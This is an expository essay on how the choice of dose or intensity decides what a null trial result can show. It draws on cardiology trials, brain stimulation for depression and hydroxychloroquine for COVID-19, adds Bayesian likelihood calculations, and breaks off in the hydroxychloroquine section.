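# How the choice of dose or intensity determines whether a null result is informative

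## What can a null result mean, and where does the dose come in?

A study has a null result when it does not detect the effect it looked for. In medicine this usually means that patients on a new treatment did no better in a trial than patients on a placebo or an older treatment. The treatment may not work, or the patients may have got too little of it, got it at the wrong time, or got so much that harm cancelled out the benefit. Tests of artificial intelligence can be ambiguous in the same way, because a model may fail a task either because it lacks the ability or because the testers allowed it too few attempts or too little computing time. A null result is informative when it would have been unlikely if the claim under test were true, and how unlikely it would have been depends heavily on the dose.

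Two heart trials from around 2000 illustrate the problem, since the dose may have been too low in one and too high in the other.

### Tirofiban and moxonidine

The TARGET trial compared tirofiban and abciximab, two drugs that stop platelets from clumping into clots. Both block the same platelet receptor, glycoprotein IIb/IIIa, and cardiologists give them to patients about to receive a stent, a small tube that holds a narrowed artery open. Topol, Moliterno and colleagues reported results for 4,809 treated patients in *Comparison of two platelet glycoprotein IIb/IIIa inhibitors, tirofiban and abciximab* (2001). They had designed the trial to show noninferiority, meaning that tirofiban was not worse than abciximab by more than an acceptable margin, but tirofiban did worse. Within 30 days, 7.6% of the tirofiban group had died, had a heart attack or needed an urgent repeat procedure, compared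 with 6.0% of the abciximab group.

Patients in the tirofiban group received an initial injection (a bolus) of 10 micrograms per kilogram just before the procedure, then a slow infusion for 18 to 24 hours. The drug's 2019 US label, the FDA's *AGGRASTAT (tirofiban hydrochloride) injection, for intravenous use*, recommends a bolus of 25 micrograms per kilogram, two and a half times as much, which blocks more than 90% of platelet clumping within ten minutes. The American College of Cardiology (2010), in a summary of TARGET under the trial's own title, judged that both groups had received "an adequate amount" of their drug because the infusions averaged 18.2 hours for tirofiban and 11.9 for abciximab. But infusion time only shows how long the drug ran, and the doubt about TARGET is whether the tirofiban dose was high enough in the first minutes, when the stent went in.

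The same label describes an earlier trial, PRISM-PLUS, in which patients with unstable heart disease received tirofiban at 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute for half an hour. That total of 12 micrograms per kilogram was only slightly more than TARGET's bolus. These patients then stayed on the drug for 48 hours while doctors stabilised them. Tirofiban with heparin cut the seven-day rate of death, heart attack and persistent ischemia (poor blood supply to the heart) to 12.9%, from 17.9% on heparin alone. The patients and outcomes differed from TARGET's, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a similar starting dose may be enough for a patient who has two days for the drug to work and too little for one already undergoing a procedure.

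MOXCON, the other trial, tested moxonidine in heart failure. Patients with heart failure have an overactive sympathetic nervous system, which drives the body's stress response, and the more active it is, the more likely they are to die. Moxonidine acts on the brain to reduce this activity. *Adverse mortality effect of central sympathetic inhibition with sustained-release moxonidine* (Cohn, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2003) reports that the trial was stopped after enrolling 1,934 of a planned 4,533 patients, because 54 patients on moxonidine had died, compared with 32 on placebo.

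The dose may have been too high. The target was 1.5 mg twice a day, which was also the top dose in a study of 268 patients by Swedberg, Bristow and colleagues (2002), *Effects of sustained-release moxonidine, an imidazoline agonist, on plasma norepinephrine*. They found that side effects increased with the dose. A later physiology paper, *Quantitative assessment of the central versus peripheral effect of intravenous clonidine*, lists a high dose without a slow build-up among several possible reasons for the failure. However, the American College of Cardiology's *Excess Mortality in CHF Patients Treated with SR Moxonidine* (2010) reports that the excess deaths occurred at all dosage levels.

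That line is weaker evidence than it looks. Patients in MOXCON started at 0.25 mg and moved up as far as they could tolerate, so the dose they were on at any given moment was not randomly assigned. Some patients on a low dose had only just started, and others may have been too ill to go higher. ICH, the international body whose drug-regulation guidelines cover Europe, Japan and the United States, warned in *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994) that such designs usually reveal little about how the effect depends on the dose unless the results are carefully analysed. Also, norepinephrine, the chemical messenger that moxonidine suppresses, fell by 18.8% on average in MOXCON, while Swedberg and colleagues had measured a 52% fall at the top dose. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that MOXCON's patients had unusually strong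 suppression. It remains a reasonable guess that the moxonidine dose was too high, but that guess is less well supported than the one that the tirofiban dose was too low.

Rapezzi, Aimo and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Reading of cardiovascular trials with neutral or negative results*, call a trial neutral if it finds no significant difference and negative if the comparator does better or the treatment causes harm. By these definitions, TARGET and MOXCON are negative trials. Their results are also null, since neither trial detected the effect its designers were looking for, and the question about dose is the same for neutral and negative trials.

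### How the dose enters the statistics

Dose is how much of an intervention people receive, including its amount, intensity, frequency and duration. Exposure is how much of it reaches the place where it is supposed to act. The same dose can produce quite different exposures. For example, tirofiban leaves the body mainly through the kidneys, and patients with severe kidney disease clear it less than half as fast as healthy people. Heramvand, Masyuk and colleagues (2022), in *Pharmacosimulation of delays and interruptions during administration of tirofiban*, modelled the drug's level in the blood under the US and European dosing schedules and found large differences between them. They also acknowledged that the blood level needed for an adequate effect on platelets is uncertain, so a blood test may not show whether a dose was adequate.

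A dose-response curve plots the size of the effect against the dose. Typically, little happens below a threshold, then the effect rises until it reaches a plateau, where more of the drug adds nothing. ICH gives the example of thiazide diuretics, which doctors for years prescribed for high blood pressure at doses far beyond the start of the plateau, causing low potassium and other metabolic problems for no extra benefit. Some curves fall again at high doses, which can happen with drugs that both stimulate and block the same receptor.

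Blaming a null result on too high a dose therefore requires more assumptions than blaming it on too low a dose. A drug whose effect has reached a plateau still beats placebo, so an excessive dose produces a null result only if the benefit shrinks as the dose rises or if side effects worsen the same outcome that the trial measures. With moxonidine, it is at least possible that side effects did this, because the outcome was death.

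Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Cohn and colleagues planned MOXCON to detect a 20% reduction in mortality, which required 724 deaths, but only 86 had occurred when the trial stopped. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. In TARGET, the rate of bad outcomes was 1.26 times as high with tirofiban as with abciximab, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.57. Tirofiban's true disadvantage could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 50%.

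Both quantities depend on the dose, though published power calculations seldom make this obvious. Suppose a hypothetical drug lowers the rate of heart attacks from 10% to 8% at its best dose. A trial with 4,000 patients in each group has about 88% power to detect that effect. If the investigators instead pick a dose on the lower part of the dose-response curve, where the rate falls only to 9.5%, the power drops to about 12%. They would need some 69,000 patients in each group to get back to 88%. If they run the trial at its original size, the confidence interval will probably exclude the two-point benefit. The investigators may then report that they have ruled out a useful effect, but the result supports that conclusion only for the dose they tested.

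Rapezzi and colleagues list four ways a trial can lack power: fewer events than expected, a smaller effect than expected, too short a follow-up, and too many patients who switch or drop out. They do not list dose, so a weak dose would be indistinguishable from a weak drug, since both would appear only as a smaller effect than expected.

### Three claims a null result may count against

When a trial fails, people tend to go from one conclusion to a much larger one, so it helps to name each claim separately.

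- The regimen claim: this drug, at this dose and on this schedule, helps these patients.
- The drug claim: the drug helps at some dose that patients can take.
- The mechanism claim: the process that the drug acts on matters in the disease.

Each claim on the list is weaker than the one before it and harder to refute. One good trial can refute a regimen claim. The drug claim is only that a workable dose exists somewhere in the usable range. If E(d) is the benefit at dose d, a trial with one dose estimates E only at that dose, and the result can be extended to other doses only with knowledge of the curve's shape. The mechanism claim could be true even if the drug fails at every usable dose, because a different drug may act on the same process more strongly, more selectively or earlier in the disease.

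The ethicists Kimmelman and London (2015) reach a similar view in discussing research policy in *The Structure of Clinical Translation*. They argue that a trial always tests a drug together with a dose, timing, patient group and supporting care, a package they call an intervention ensemble. A single drug can be part of a practically infinite number of ensembles. If researchers rush one into a large trial before they have explored the doses, a negative finding rules out that ensemble and is otherwise "mostly uninformative". It supports a wider conclusion only if there was good reason to think that the ensemble was close to the best available.

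The TARGET trial, for example, is strong evidence against the regimen claim, that a 10-microgram bolus of tirofiban protects stent patients as well as abciximab does, but it provides almost no evidence about the drug claim. According to *Is There Still a Role for Glycoprotein IIb/IIIa Antagonists*, a review of the drug class, researchers later raised the bolus to 25 micrograms to match abciximab's effect on platelets. Heramvand and colleagues note that the RESTORE trial found no significant benefit from a 10-microgram bolus, whereas the ADVANCE trial found one from 25 micrograms in 2004. These results support the drug claim but do not prove it, because separate trials differ in much besides dose, and ADVANCE took high-risk patients. The FDA approved the larger bolus in 2013. The TENACITY trial, which compared the higher dose with abciximab, might have settled the question, but Berger, Williams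 and colleagues (2013) report that its sponsor stopped it for financial reasons after 383 of about 8,000 patients.

As for the mechanism claim, TARGET could not have counted against it. The winning drug blocks the same receptor.

MOXCON more than refutes the regimen claim, since the regimen probably killed people. It bears on the drug claim only through the deaths at lower doses, which are hard to interpret because patients were moving up the dose scale. It does bear on the mechanism, because norepinephrine fell as intended, so the result can't be blamed on moxonidine failing to reach its target. Cohn and colleagues cautiously concluded that the result raises concerns about general suppression of the sympathetic system in heart failure. Yet beta-blockers, which shield the heart from the same system, reduce deaths in these patients. *Pharmacologic pitfalls in heart failure*, an expert consensus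 document, reports the speculation that moxonidine cut sympathetic activity so suddenly and so far that the heart had no reserve left under acute stress. On that account, sympathetic overactivity does matter in the disease, and MOXCON discredited only a particular way of treating it.

So a failed trial can count against the proposed mechanism as well as the drug. London and Kimmelman argue in *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure* that theories of disease guide the choice of drugs, and that only studies in human patients can finally confirm or discredit those theories. They are right, but a failed trial can discredit a theory only if the drug had a fair chance to act.

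### When the regimen is all that matters

A strong pragmatic reply to all this is that people choosing between treatments need results only for the doses tested. A cardiologist in 2001 with a patient waiting for a stent had two drugs at their tested doses, and TARGET showed which to use. An insurer deciding what to pay for was in much the same position. Neither needed a theory about what a bigger bolus might do. London and Kimmelman (2019) write in *Clinical Trial Portfolios* that a negative early trial is valuable because clinicians, policy-makers and patients learn that the drug is unlikely to help "when delivered as tested". Rapezzi and colleagues likewise limit what can be concluded from a sound null trial to the setting in which it took place.

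Moxonidine supports the pragmatic case even more strongly. The consensus document advises doctors to avoid it in patients whose hearts pump weakly, although no trial has shown that a low dose, built up slowly, would do harm. That seems the right advice because beta-blockers are available and excess deaths are on record, and no one is obliged to keep testing a drug just because the claim about it remains open.

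The reply fails when someone has to decide about something other than the tested regimen. A company deciding whether to run a second trial or abandon the drug needs to know whether the drug claim is true. So does a doctor who can raise the dose by drawing up a larger syringe. Researchers with a different compound aimed at the same process need to know whether the mechanism claim is true, and if they infer it from a trial with a poor dose, they may drop a good idea. We can calculate how far a null result should change any of these people's minds if we estimate how likely the dose was to be adequate.

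### A failed drug or a failed study

A null result can also come from a flaw in the trial itself. If patients skip their pills, the outcome measure is too noisy, or the placebo group improves so much that it leaves no room for the drug to do better, then even an effective drug at a good dose will look useless.

ICH's 1994 guideline recommends considering a third group in placebo-controlled trials, which receives a drug already known to work as a positive control. Suppose the new drug does no better than placebo. If the established drug does beat placebo, the study was able to detect an effect and the new drug did not produce one. If the established drug fails too, the study could not distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one, so it did not test the new drug. ICH describes this as the difference between an ineffective drug and an "ineffective" study, and calls the latter "null,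 no test". The ability that such a study lacks is called assay sensitivity.

The distinction is useful, but it leaves out the dose. If a trial gives the established drug at its proper dose and the new one at a third of the dose it needs, the results will show the same pattern that ICH assigns to an ineffective drug, even though the new drug might have worked at an adequate dose. TARGET comes close to this. It had no placebo group, so it cannot show whether the 10-microgram bolus had any effect, but it did detect a difference of 1.6 percentage points between two active drugs. The trial was therefore not "no test", but it did not show what 25 micrograms would have done.

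## How far should a null result at one dose change our minds?

Suppose that, before a trial starts, well-informed people think there is a 30% chance that a drug works at some dose patients can take. The trial then tests one dose and finds no benefit. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, the chance they should now assign can be as low as 4% or close to 30%, depending on how likely the dose was to be adequate.

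### The likelihood ratio of a null result

Suppose a trial has 90% power to detect the drug's effect at an adequate dose. The chance that a useless drug looks beneficial by luck, α, is 2.5%, which is the favourable half of the usual 5% significance level. Let d be the probability that the chosen dose is adequate if the drug works at all. We assume for now that an inadequate dose does nothing.

Suppose 1,000 such drugs are each tested in one trial, and d is 0.5. Of the 300 drugs that work, 150 get an adequate dose, and 15 of their trials give null results. The other 150 get a dose that has no effect, and about 146 of their trials give null results. Trials of the 700 drugs that don't work give about 683 more. Of the 844 null results in total, 161 (19%) come from drugs that work.

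The general formula is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a null result if the drug works divided by its probability if the drug does not:

LR = [d(1 − power) + (1 − d)(1 − α)] / (1 − α)

The new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.43. When d is 0.5, the ratio is 0.55, so the new odds are 0.24 and the new probability is again 19%.

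Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, recommended this odds form of the rule for its simplicity. Ciampi and Till (1980), in *Null results in clinical trials*, had already worked out the ratio for a null result as (1 − α) divided by the chance of missing a real effect, or 9.75 here in favour of "no effect". Their ratio is the reciprocal of the formula above with d equal to 1, so it assumes that the dose was right.

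The table shows what happens without that assumption, for three prior probabilities.

| d | Likelihood ratio | Prior 10% | Prior 30% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 3% | 11% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 6% | 19% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 8% | 26% | 45% |

If we initially give a drug a 30% chance of working, a null result at a dose that was certainly adequate leaves little chance that it works. If the dose had only a one-in-five chance of being adequate, the same result should barely change our estimate.

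### Why a larger trial does not rescue a doubtful dose

With d at 0.5, we start with a 15% chance that the drug works and the dose is right, a 15% chance that the drug works but the dose is wrong, and a 70% chance that the drug does not work. After the null result, these become about 2%, 17% and 81%. The trial has almost ruled out the regimen claim, that the drug helps at the tested dose. But it has not changed the relative odds of the other two possibilities, because both produce null results equally often.

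Adding patients cannot change those odds either. As power approaches 100%, the likelihood ratio approaches 1 − d. With d at 0.5, a null result cannot lower the probability that the drug works below about 18%, however large the trial. Raising the power from 90% to 99% takes about 75% more patients and lowers the probability by just over one percentage point. Choosing the dose well enough to raise d from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the probability from 19% to 11% with no extra patients. Testing several doses also raises d, but reduces power somewhat.

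Repeating the trial at the same dose has the same limitation, because if the dose was wrong in the first trial, it is wrong in the second too. A second null result therefore brings the probability down to 18%, not the roughly 12% we would get by applying the ratio of 0.55 twice. The same limitation applies to a review that pools ten null trials if all ten copied their dose from the same early study, and to a test in which an AI model fails a task fifty times with the same poor instructions.

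Doubt about the dose weakens a positive result much less than a null one. Pauker gives the likelihood ratio for a positive study as power divided by α, which is 36 here and would raise the probability from 30% to 94%. With d at 0.5, the ratio falls to 18.5, but the probability still rises to 89%. An inadequate dose rarely produces a false positive, so readers who see a positive result can usually stop worrying about whether the dose was adequate.

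### Doses that are partly adequate

Real doses are seldom either fully adequate or useless. Pharmacologists often describe the relation between dose and effect with the Emax curve:

effect = Emax × dose / (ED50 + dose)

Emax is the largest effect the drug can produce, and ED50 is the dose that produces half of it. A quarter of the ED50 gives 20% of Emax. Four times the ED50 gives 80%, and further increases add less and less.

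Power falls faster than the effect does. If a trial has 90% power to detect the full effect, the expected estimate is 3.24 times the standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the estimate). The estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. At half the full effect, the expected estimate is only 1.62 standard errors, so power drops to about 37%. At a fifth of the full effect, power is about 10%. If the treatment had a 30% chance of working before the trial, a null result lowers that to 22% at half the full effect and to 28% at a fifth.

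Usually nobody knows the ED50 before a large trial, but we can average over its plausible values. Suppose the tested dose is equally likely to be four times the ED50, equal to it, or a quarter of it. The average power is then 40%, and a null result lowers the probability from 30% to 21%. The yes-or-no formula gives the same answer when d is about 0.43, so d can summarize a more complicated opinion about the dose-response curve.

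Larger trials help more under the Emax curve, because every dose has some effect that extra patients help to detect. Quadrupling the trial in the last example would lower the probability to 11% instead of 21%. But detecting a fifth of the full effect with 90% power takes 25 times as many patients as detecting all of it. And if a drug does nothing below some threshold, which the simple Emax curve does not allow for, the floor of 1 − d applies again.

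### Precise answers at the wrong dose

A common definition of an informative trial does not mention dose. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) calls a trial informative if it lets us conclude with confidence that an intervention is effective or that it is ineffective. On this account, whether a trial is informative depends on the size of the effect and on precision (how narrow the confidence interval is). *Promoting Learning from Null or Negative Results in Prevention Science Trials* (Axford, Berry and colleagues, 2020) repeats the definition for programmes that aim to prevent social and health problems.

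Lortie-Forgues and Inglis examined 141 large randomised trials in schools, commissioned by two public-interest funders in the UK and the US. The trials included more than 1.2 million pupils in total. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, while the average confidence interval was 0.30 standard deviations wide. They calculated a Bayes factor for each trial, which is how probable the data are if the intervention has a plausible effect, divided by how probable they are if it has none. In 40% of the trials, the Bayes factor was between one third and three, which they counted as uninformative. Another 38% of the trials supported "no effect".

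The regimen claim should be judged by precision, and many of these trials were not precise enough to support it. But even a narrow interval does not settle the drug and mechanism claims. If a tutoring programme would help pupils at three sessions a week but a trial gives them only one, adding pupils makes the estimate for one session more precise without showing whether three would help.

Sims, Anders and colleagues write in *Experimental education research* that any one intervention is only one of many ways to put a theory into practice. They found no appreciable gain in the precision of the British funder's trials up to 2025, and they recommend that researchers use experiments mainly to test theories rather than to rank programmes. If researchers do this, dose will matter more, because a theory should be tested with a strong version of the programme.

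Lortie-Forgues and Inglis list poor design or delivery among three possible reasons for the disappointing results. In the British sample, trials under near-ideal conditions had an average effect of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for those under ordinary conditions. We would expect this difference if weak delivery were part of the problem, but it was one of several comparisons and only just reached significance.

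Dose also affects the Bayes factor, because calculating it requires specifying how large an effect to expect if the intervention works. Simpson, in *Whose Prior is it Anyway*, objected that the label "uninformative" depends on this choice. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, in *The value of consensus priors*, replied that varying it does not substantially alter their conclusions. That may well be true of the 141 trials as a group, but the choice can change how a single trial is classified. For a trial of median precision that observed exactly no difference, the expected effects that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis used give a Bayes factor of about 0.29, which counts as support for "no effect". If delivery was so weak that pupils could have received only half the expected benefit, the Bayes factor becomes 0.52 and the same data count as uninformative.

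*Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* (Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues, 2018) re-examined 43 null results from one year of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On average, it found strong evidence that the treatments had no effect, and sample size predicted the strength of that evidence better than the p-value did. When the dose is in doubt, though, a null result from a large sample is much weaker evidence that the drug itself has no effect.

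### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo developed a similar idea without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) argues that a claim has not passed a severe test if little or nothing has been done to refute it. For a severe test, Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, require that the data agree with the claim and that the test would very likely have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

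In one example, researchers test whether an average is 12 or higher than 12. The standard error is 0.2, and the sample average of 12.3 is not significantly above 12. This null result hardly tests the claim that the true average is no more than 12.1. If it were 12.1, the sample average would exceed 12.3 only 16% of the time, so the claim has a severity of 0.16. The result is a severe test of the claim that the true average is no more than 13, which has a severity of 0.9997.

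Mayo and Spanos trace this reasoning to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who argued in the 1950s that a failure to reject a hypothesis supports it only if the test had high power, such as 95%. They refine his rule by using the observed result instead of the cut-off for significance. Glymour objects in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* that if the true effect lies exactly at the limit the claim allows, the claim will wrongly pass a fixed standard of 95% severity 5% of the time however large the sample grows, whereas power keeps rising towards 100%. Neither high power nor high severity makes up for a poor dose.

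Suppose a drug works at some usable dose, and the probability d that the trial used an effective dose is 0.5. A trial with 90% power at an effective dose then has a 46% chance of a positive result, so it is far from a severe test of the claim that the drug does not work at any usable dose. Mayo would probably not accept even this figure, because it averages over a degree of belief about the dose. Without d, we have to consider the case in which the drug works but the trial used an ineffective dose, where the chance of a positive result is 2.5%. By that standard, the null result does not test the claim until someone checks the dose separately.

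### Which assumption to blame

The prediction that patients in a trial will improve depends on the drug working, the dose being adequate, patients taking it, and so on. Philosophers call the assumptions other than the drug working auxiliary hypotheses. When the prediction fails, it is hard to know which assumption to reject, a difficulty known as the Duhem–Quine problem.

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, made this point in the early twentieth century. His *Physical Theory and Experiment* discusses Otto Wiener's experiment on polarised light. F. E. Neumann's theory about the direction in which such light vibrates implied that bands should appear near a mirror. They did not, and Wiener rejected the theory. But the prediction also relied on an assumption about how to measure the intensity of light, and Henri Poincaré showed that physicists could keep Neumann's theory by changing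 that assumption. If an experimenter nevertheless blames the hypothesis under test, Duhem writes, "the validity of his conclusion is as great as the validity of his confidence" in the other assumptions. In a drug trial, d measures that confidence for one of the assumptions.

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, went further. He argued that our statements about the world can be tested against experience only as a group, and that we can hold on to any one of them if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. Logically, then, we can always blame the dose for a failed trial, but the failure makes that explanation only slightly more probable. In the example with d at 0.5, a null result lowers the chance that the drug works from 30% to 19%, and raises the chance that it works but had the wrong dose from 15% to just 17%.

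If the drug does work, the null result raises the probability that the dose was wrong from 50% to 91%. A supporter of the drug might then set d, the probability that the dose was adequate, to 0.09 and calculate that the drug still has a 28% chance of working. That counts the null result twice, because the formula already accounts for what the result implies about the dose. d has to be the value that was reasonable before anyone saw the outcome.

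Duhem thought that scientists settle such disputes by "good sense", which he admitted is vague and differs from person to person. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997), Mayo argues that degrees of belief do not settle them either, and that scientists succeed by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately from the main one. She is right that the formula cannot identify which hypothesis is at fault, because a single-dose trial contains almost no information about that. But the formula does show how much the uncertainty matters, and a separate test of the dose would change d. With tirofiban, for instance, researchers could measure how completely a bolus stopped platelets from clumping, without waiting to count heart attacks.

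### Choosing d and reporting a range

Since d is a judgement, investigators can obtain it by asking several people who know the drug class, "If this drug works at some dose that patients can take, how likely is the trial's dose to produce the effect we have planned for?" Someone who doubts the drug can still give a high value for d, because the question assumes that the drug works at some dose. Each expert should answer alone, before the results are known, and give reasons.

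To estimate the prior probability, Ciampi and Till suggest either asking experts for a yes or no and taking the fraction who say yes, or asking each for odds, which captures more of what they think. They warn that if the answers vary widely, it may be hard to agree on how to use them. There is also little reason to trust the numbers very far. *Effect sizes in ongoing randomized controlled critical care trials* reports a survey in which clinicians gave low prior probabilities for trials then under way, and it acknowledges that nobody knew how accurate these were.

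If nobody recorded d in advance, a research team can still reduce the bias in a later estimate. Axford and colleagues recommend that the team first discuss how well the intervention was delivered, and then look at the outcomes, initially without knowing which group is which. They report that this led to less biased reflection in two recent trials. Team members who estimate d during the first discussion can't adjust it to explain away a null result, because they haven't seen the outcomes yet.

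The next step is to vary d, as statisticians already do with priors. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* reanalysed 169 outcomes from 130 negative trials using neutral priors, with sceptical priors as a check. If experts put d between 0.5 and 0.8, the report of a null result can state that a 30% prior falls to 11–19%. If the prior could be anything from 10% to 50%, the range widens to 3–36%. A single figure would hide a disagreement that the trial did not resolve.

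The decision often does not require an exact value of d. Suppose a company with a 30% prior would pay for another trial only if the drug still had at least a 15% chance of working. Its decision would change at a d of about 0.66. If every expert estimates d to be above that, the company should stop, and if every expert estimates it to be below, the company should try another dose. If the estimates fall on both sides, the company should find out more about the dose before deciding.

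## How are doses and intensities chosen, and what goes wrong?

An expert estimating d, the probability that a trial's dose was adequate, has to know where the dose came from. Some investigators copy it from earlier studies, some calculate it from laboratory measurements, and some try to reproduce in patients an intensity that worked in animals. These methods fail in different ways, and how a method fails affects what a null result can mean.

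### Copying a dose: brain stimulation for depression

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) sends a weak current through the head between two electrodes on the scalp. Psychiatrists are testing it as a treatment for depression, usually at 2 milliamps (mA), with the positive electrode (the anode) over the left prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead.

The choice of current goes back to experiments on movement. In *Excitability changes induced in the human motor cortex* (2000), Nitsche and Paulus ran currents of up to 1 mA over the part of the brain that controls the hand, then used a magnetic pulse to make a hand muscle twitch and measured the size of the twitch. A few minutes of current changed that size by up to 40%, increasing it when the anode was over the hand area and decreasing it when the negative electrode (the cathode) was there. The change lasted for several minutes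 after the current stopped.

Depression researchers adopted the method. A small trial in 2006 kept the current at 1 mA and moved the anode to the prefrontal cortex. A larger one in 2008 used 2 mA, which became the usual setting. No comparison of several currents in depressed patients preceded either trial. The cathode's position has a similar history. Blumberger, Tran and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Double-Blind Sham-Controlled Study of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, noted that most earlier controlled trials had put it over a control location, such as the area above the eye. They tried the right prefrontal cortex instead, because several studies without a control group had suggested this worked.

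Hand twitches are a doubtful guide to mood, and their response to current is also complicated. In 2013, researchers found that 20 minutes at 2 mA under the cathode made the hand's response larger, although 1 mA had made it smaller. If doubling the current can reverse the effect in the motor cortex, it isn't safe to assume that a higher current will produce a stronger effect in the prefrontal cortex.

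It also took until the 2010s to find out how much of the current's effect reaches the brain. In *Measurements and models of electric fields in the in vivo human brain* (2017), Huang and colleagues combined direct recordings from electrodes already implanted in ten epilepsy patients with models of how current flows through each patient's head. At 2 mA, the electric field in the cortex reached about 0.8 volts per metre, which is around the lowest field that has an effect in animal studies. The field also varies from person to person, because skulls and brains differ in shape and thickness. The same 2 mA dose may therefore produce enough exposure in one patient and too little in another.

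The DepressionDC trial used this inherited dose at eight psychiatric centres in Germany, in patients whose depression had not responded to standard antidepressants (SSRIs). According to *Neurocognitive function as outcome and predictor for prefrontal transcranial direct current stimulation*, a later analysis of the trial, patients had 24 half-hour sessions over six weeks. The active group received 2 mA, and the sham group received only a brief current that felt similar on the skin. Burkhardt and colleagues published the main result in 2023. Among 150 patients, scores on a 60-point depression scale fell by 8.2 points with active stimulation and 8.0 with sham. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.4 points in favour of sham to 2.9 points in favour of active stimulation.

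This is good evidence against the claim that this regimen helps, because the interval includes at most a modest benefit. It is much weaker evidence about whether some other current or schedule would help. If 2 mA produces a field near the minimum effective strength, the field may have been too weak in many of the patients.

But a weak current can't easily explain DepressionDC's null result, because other trials have found a benefit at the same setting. *Home-based transcranial direct current stimulation treatment for major depressive disorder* reports a trial in which 174 patients treated themselves at home under remote supervision, also at 2 mA for half an hour. Scores on a different depression scale improved by 9.4 points with active stimulation and 7.1 with sham. An earlier review of 12 sham-controlled trials, *Is transcranial direct current stimulation, alone or in combination with antidepressant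 medications*, also found lower depression scores after active stimulation. If these results are right, 2 mA is enough for at least some patients. The home-based trial scheduled 36 sessions over ten weeks, 50% more sessions than DepressionDC, so the number of sessions may have mattered more than the current. Differences between the patients, or chance, could also explain the trials' different results. *Adjunctive duration-doubled transcranial direct current stimulation for the treatment of depressive patients* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of a sham-controlled trial that doubles the duration of stimulation.

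Research teams have some good reasons to copy a dose from earlier trials. If each team picked its own current, no one could tell whether two trials disagreed because of the current or because of the patients. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, a review of the technique's use in adolescents, already lists varied settings and durations among the reasons results in adults are hard to interpret. A familiar dose also has a safety record. Patients could use 2 mA at home partly because thousands of earlier sessions had caused little harm. In the home-based trial, active and sham patients dropped out at similar rates. A team that wanted to use 4 mA would have to build such a record first.

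Safety and comparability with earlier studies are good reasons to include the usual dose in a trial, but they give no reason to think that it is the best dose, or even an adequate one. A current can be safe and comparable and still be too weak. Testers of AI models take the same risk when they copy a token budget, the cap on how much text a model may read and write, from an older benchmark.

### Calculating a dose: hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19

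In early 2020, doctors had no established dose of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. The drug had long been used to treat malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, and it had slowed the new coronavirus in laboratory cells. The investigators in RECOVERY, a trial in 176 British hospital organisations, therefore had to work out a dose from first principles. Horby, Mafham and colleagues (2020) reported the trial's result. White, Watson and colleagues (2020) describe the pharmacology in *COVID-19 prevention and treatment*, and three of them also helped to write the RECOVERY paper.

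The calculation began with an experiment in a standard laboratory line of monkey kidney cells. *In Vitro Antiviral Activity and Projection of Optimized Dosing Design of Hydroxychloroquine* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2020) reports that in infected cells the drug had an EC50, the concentration that produces half of its maximum effect on the virus, of 0.72 micromolar (μM). This was an optimistic starting value because it is near the bottom of the published range. *Favipiravir at high doses has potent antiviral activity in SARS-CoV-2−infected hamsters* cites values from 0.7 to 17.3 μM, with a median of 4.5 μM.

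White and colleagues next converted this figure into a blood level. They assumed that 0.72 μM in the dish was equivalent to 0.72 μM in plasma, the liquid part of blood. Whole blood has a higher concentration of the drug than plasma because blood cells and platelets absorb it. They assumed a whole-blood-to-plasma ratio of 4, which gave an EC50 of 2.88 μM. Published estimates of that ratio range from 3 to 10, so the EC50 in whole blood could be from about 2 to 7 μM even if 0.72 μM was right.

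The virus does its damage in the lungs, however, and only free drug (drug not bound to proteins) can pass from the blood into the cells that line the airways. White and colleagues assumed that the drug level inside those cells rises and falls with the free level in the blood. They also pointed out that nobody knew how much of the drug in the laboratory dishes had been free, and they called their blood figures a rough approximation.

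To find an upper limit, White and colleagues used records of 258 people in France who had poisoned themselves with chloroquine, a close relative of the drug. No one with less than 15 μM in their blood on admission had died. That measurement included a breakdown product of chloroquine, so they lowered the limit to about 10 μM.

Finally, they simulated blood levels over time to find a schedule that would raise them quickly without passing the limit. Because hydroxychloroquine spreads widely through the body's tissues and leaves slowly, a constant daily dose takes weeks to reach a steady level, which was too long for patients in hospital with COVID-19. Horby and colleagues also wanted blood levels "as high as safely possible", so RECOVERY gave a large loading dose of 800 mg at the start and again six hours later, followed by 400 mg every 12 hours, for up to ten days in total.

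Even if all these assumptions were correct, the drug could not have suppressed the virus completely. On the Emax curve, a blood level at the 10 μM limit gives 78% of the maximum effect if the EC50 in blood is 2.88 μM. If the EC50 in cells is instead 4.5 μM, the median of the published values, the effect drops to 36%.

#### A two-hundredfold error

Yao and colleagues had used a different method to extrapolate from cell culture to the lung, and many other teams relied on it when choosing doses. In rats, lung tissue holds far more chloroquine than plasma does. The team assumed that hydroxychloroquine would build up in human lungs in the same way, and estimated that its level there would be 21 to 169 times the EC50, enough to produce at least 95% of the maximum effect on the virus.

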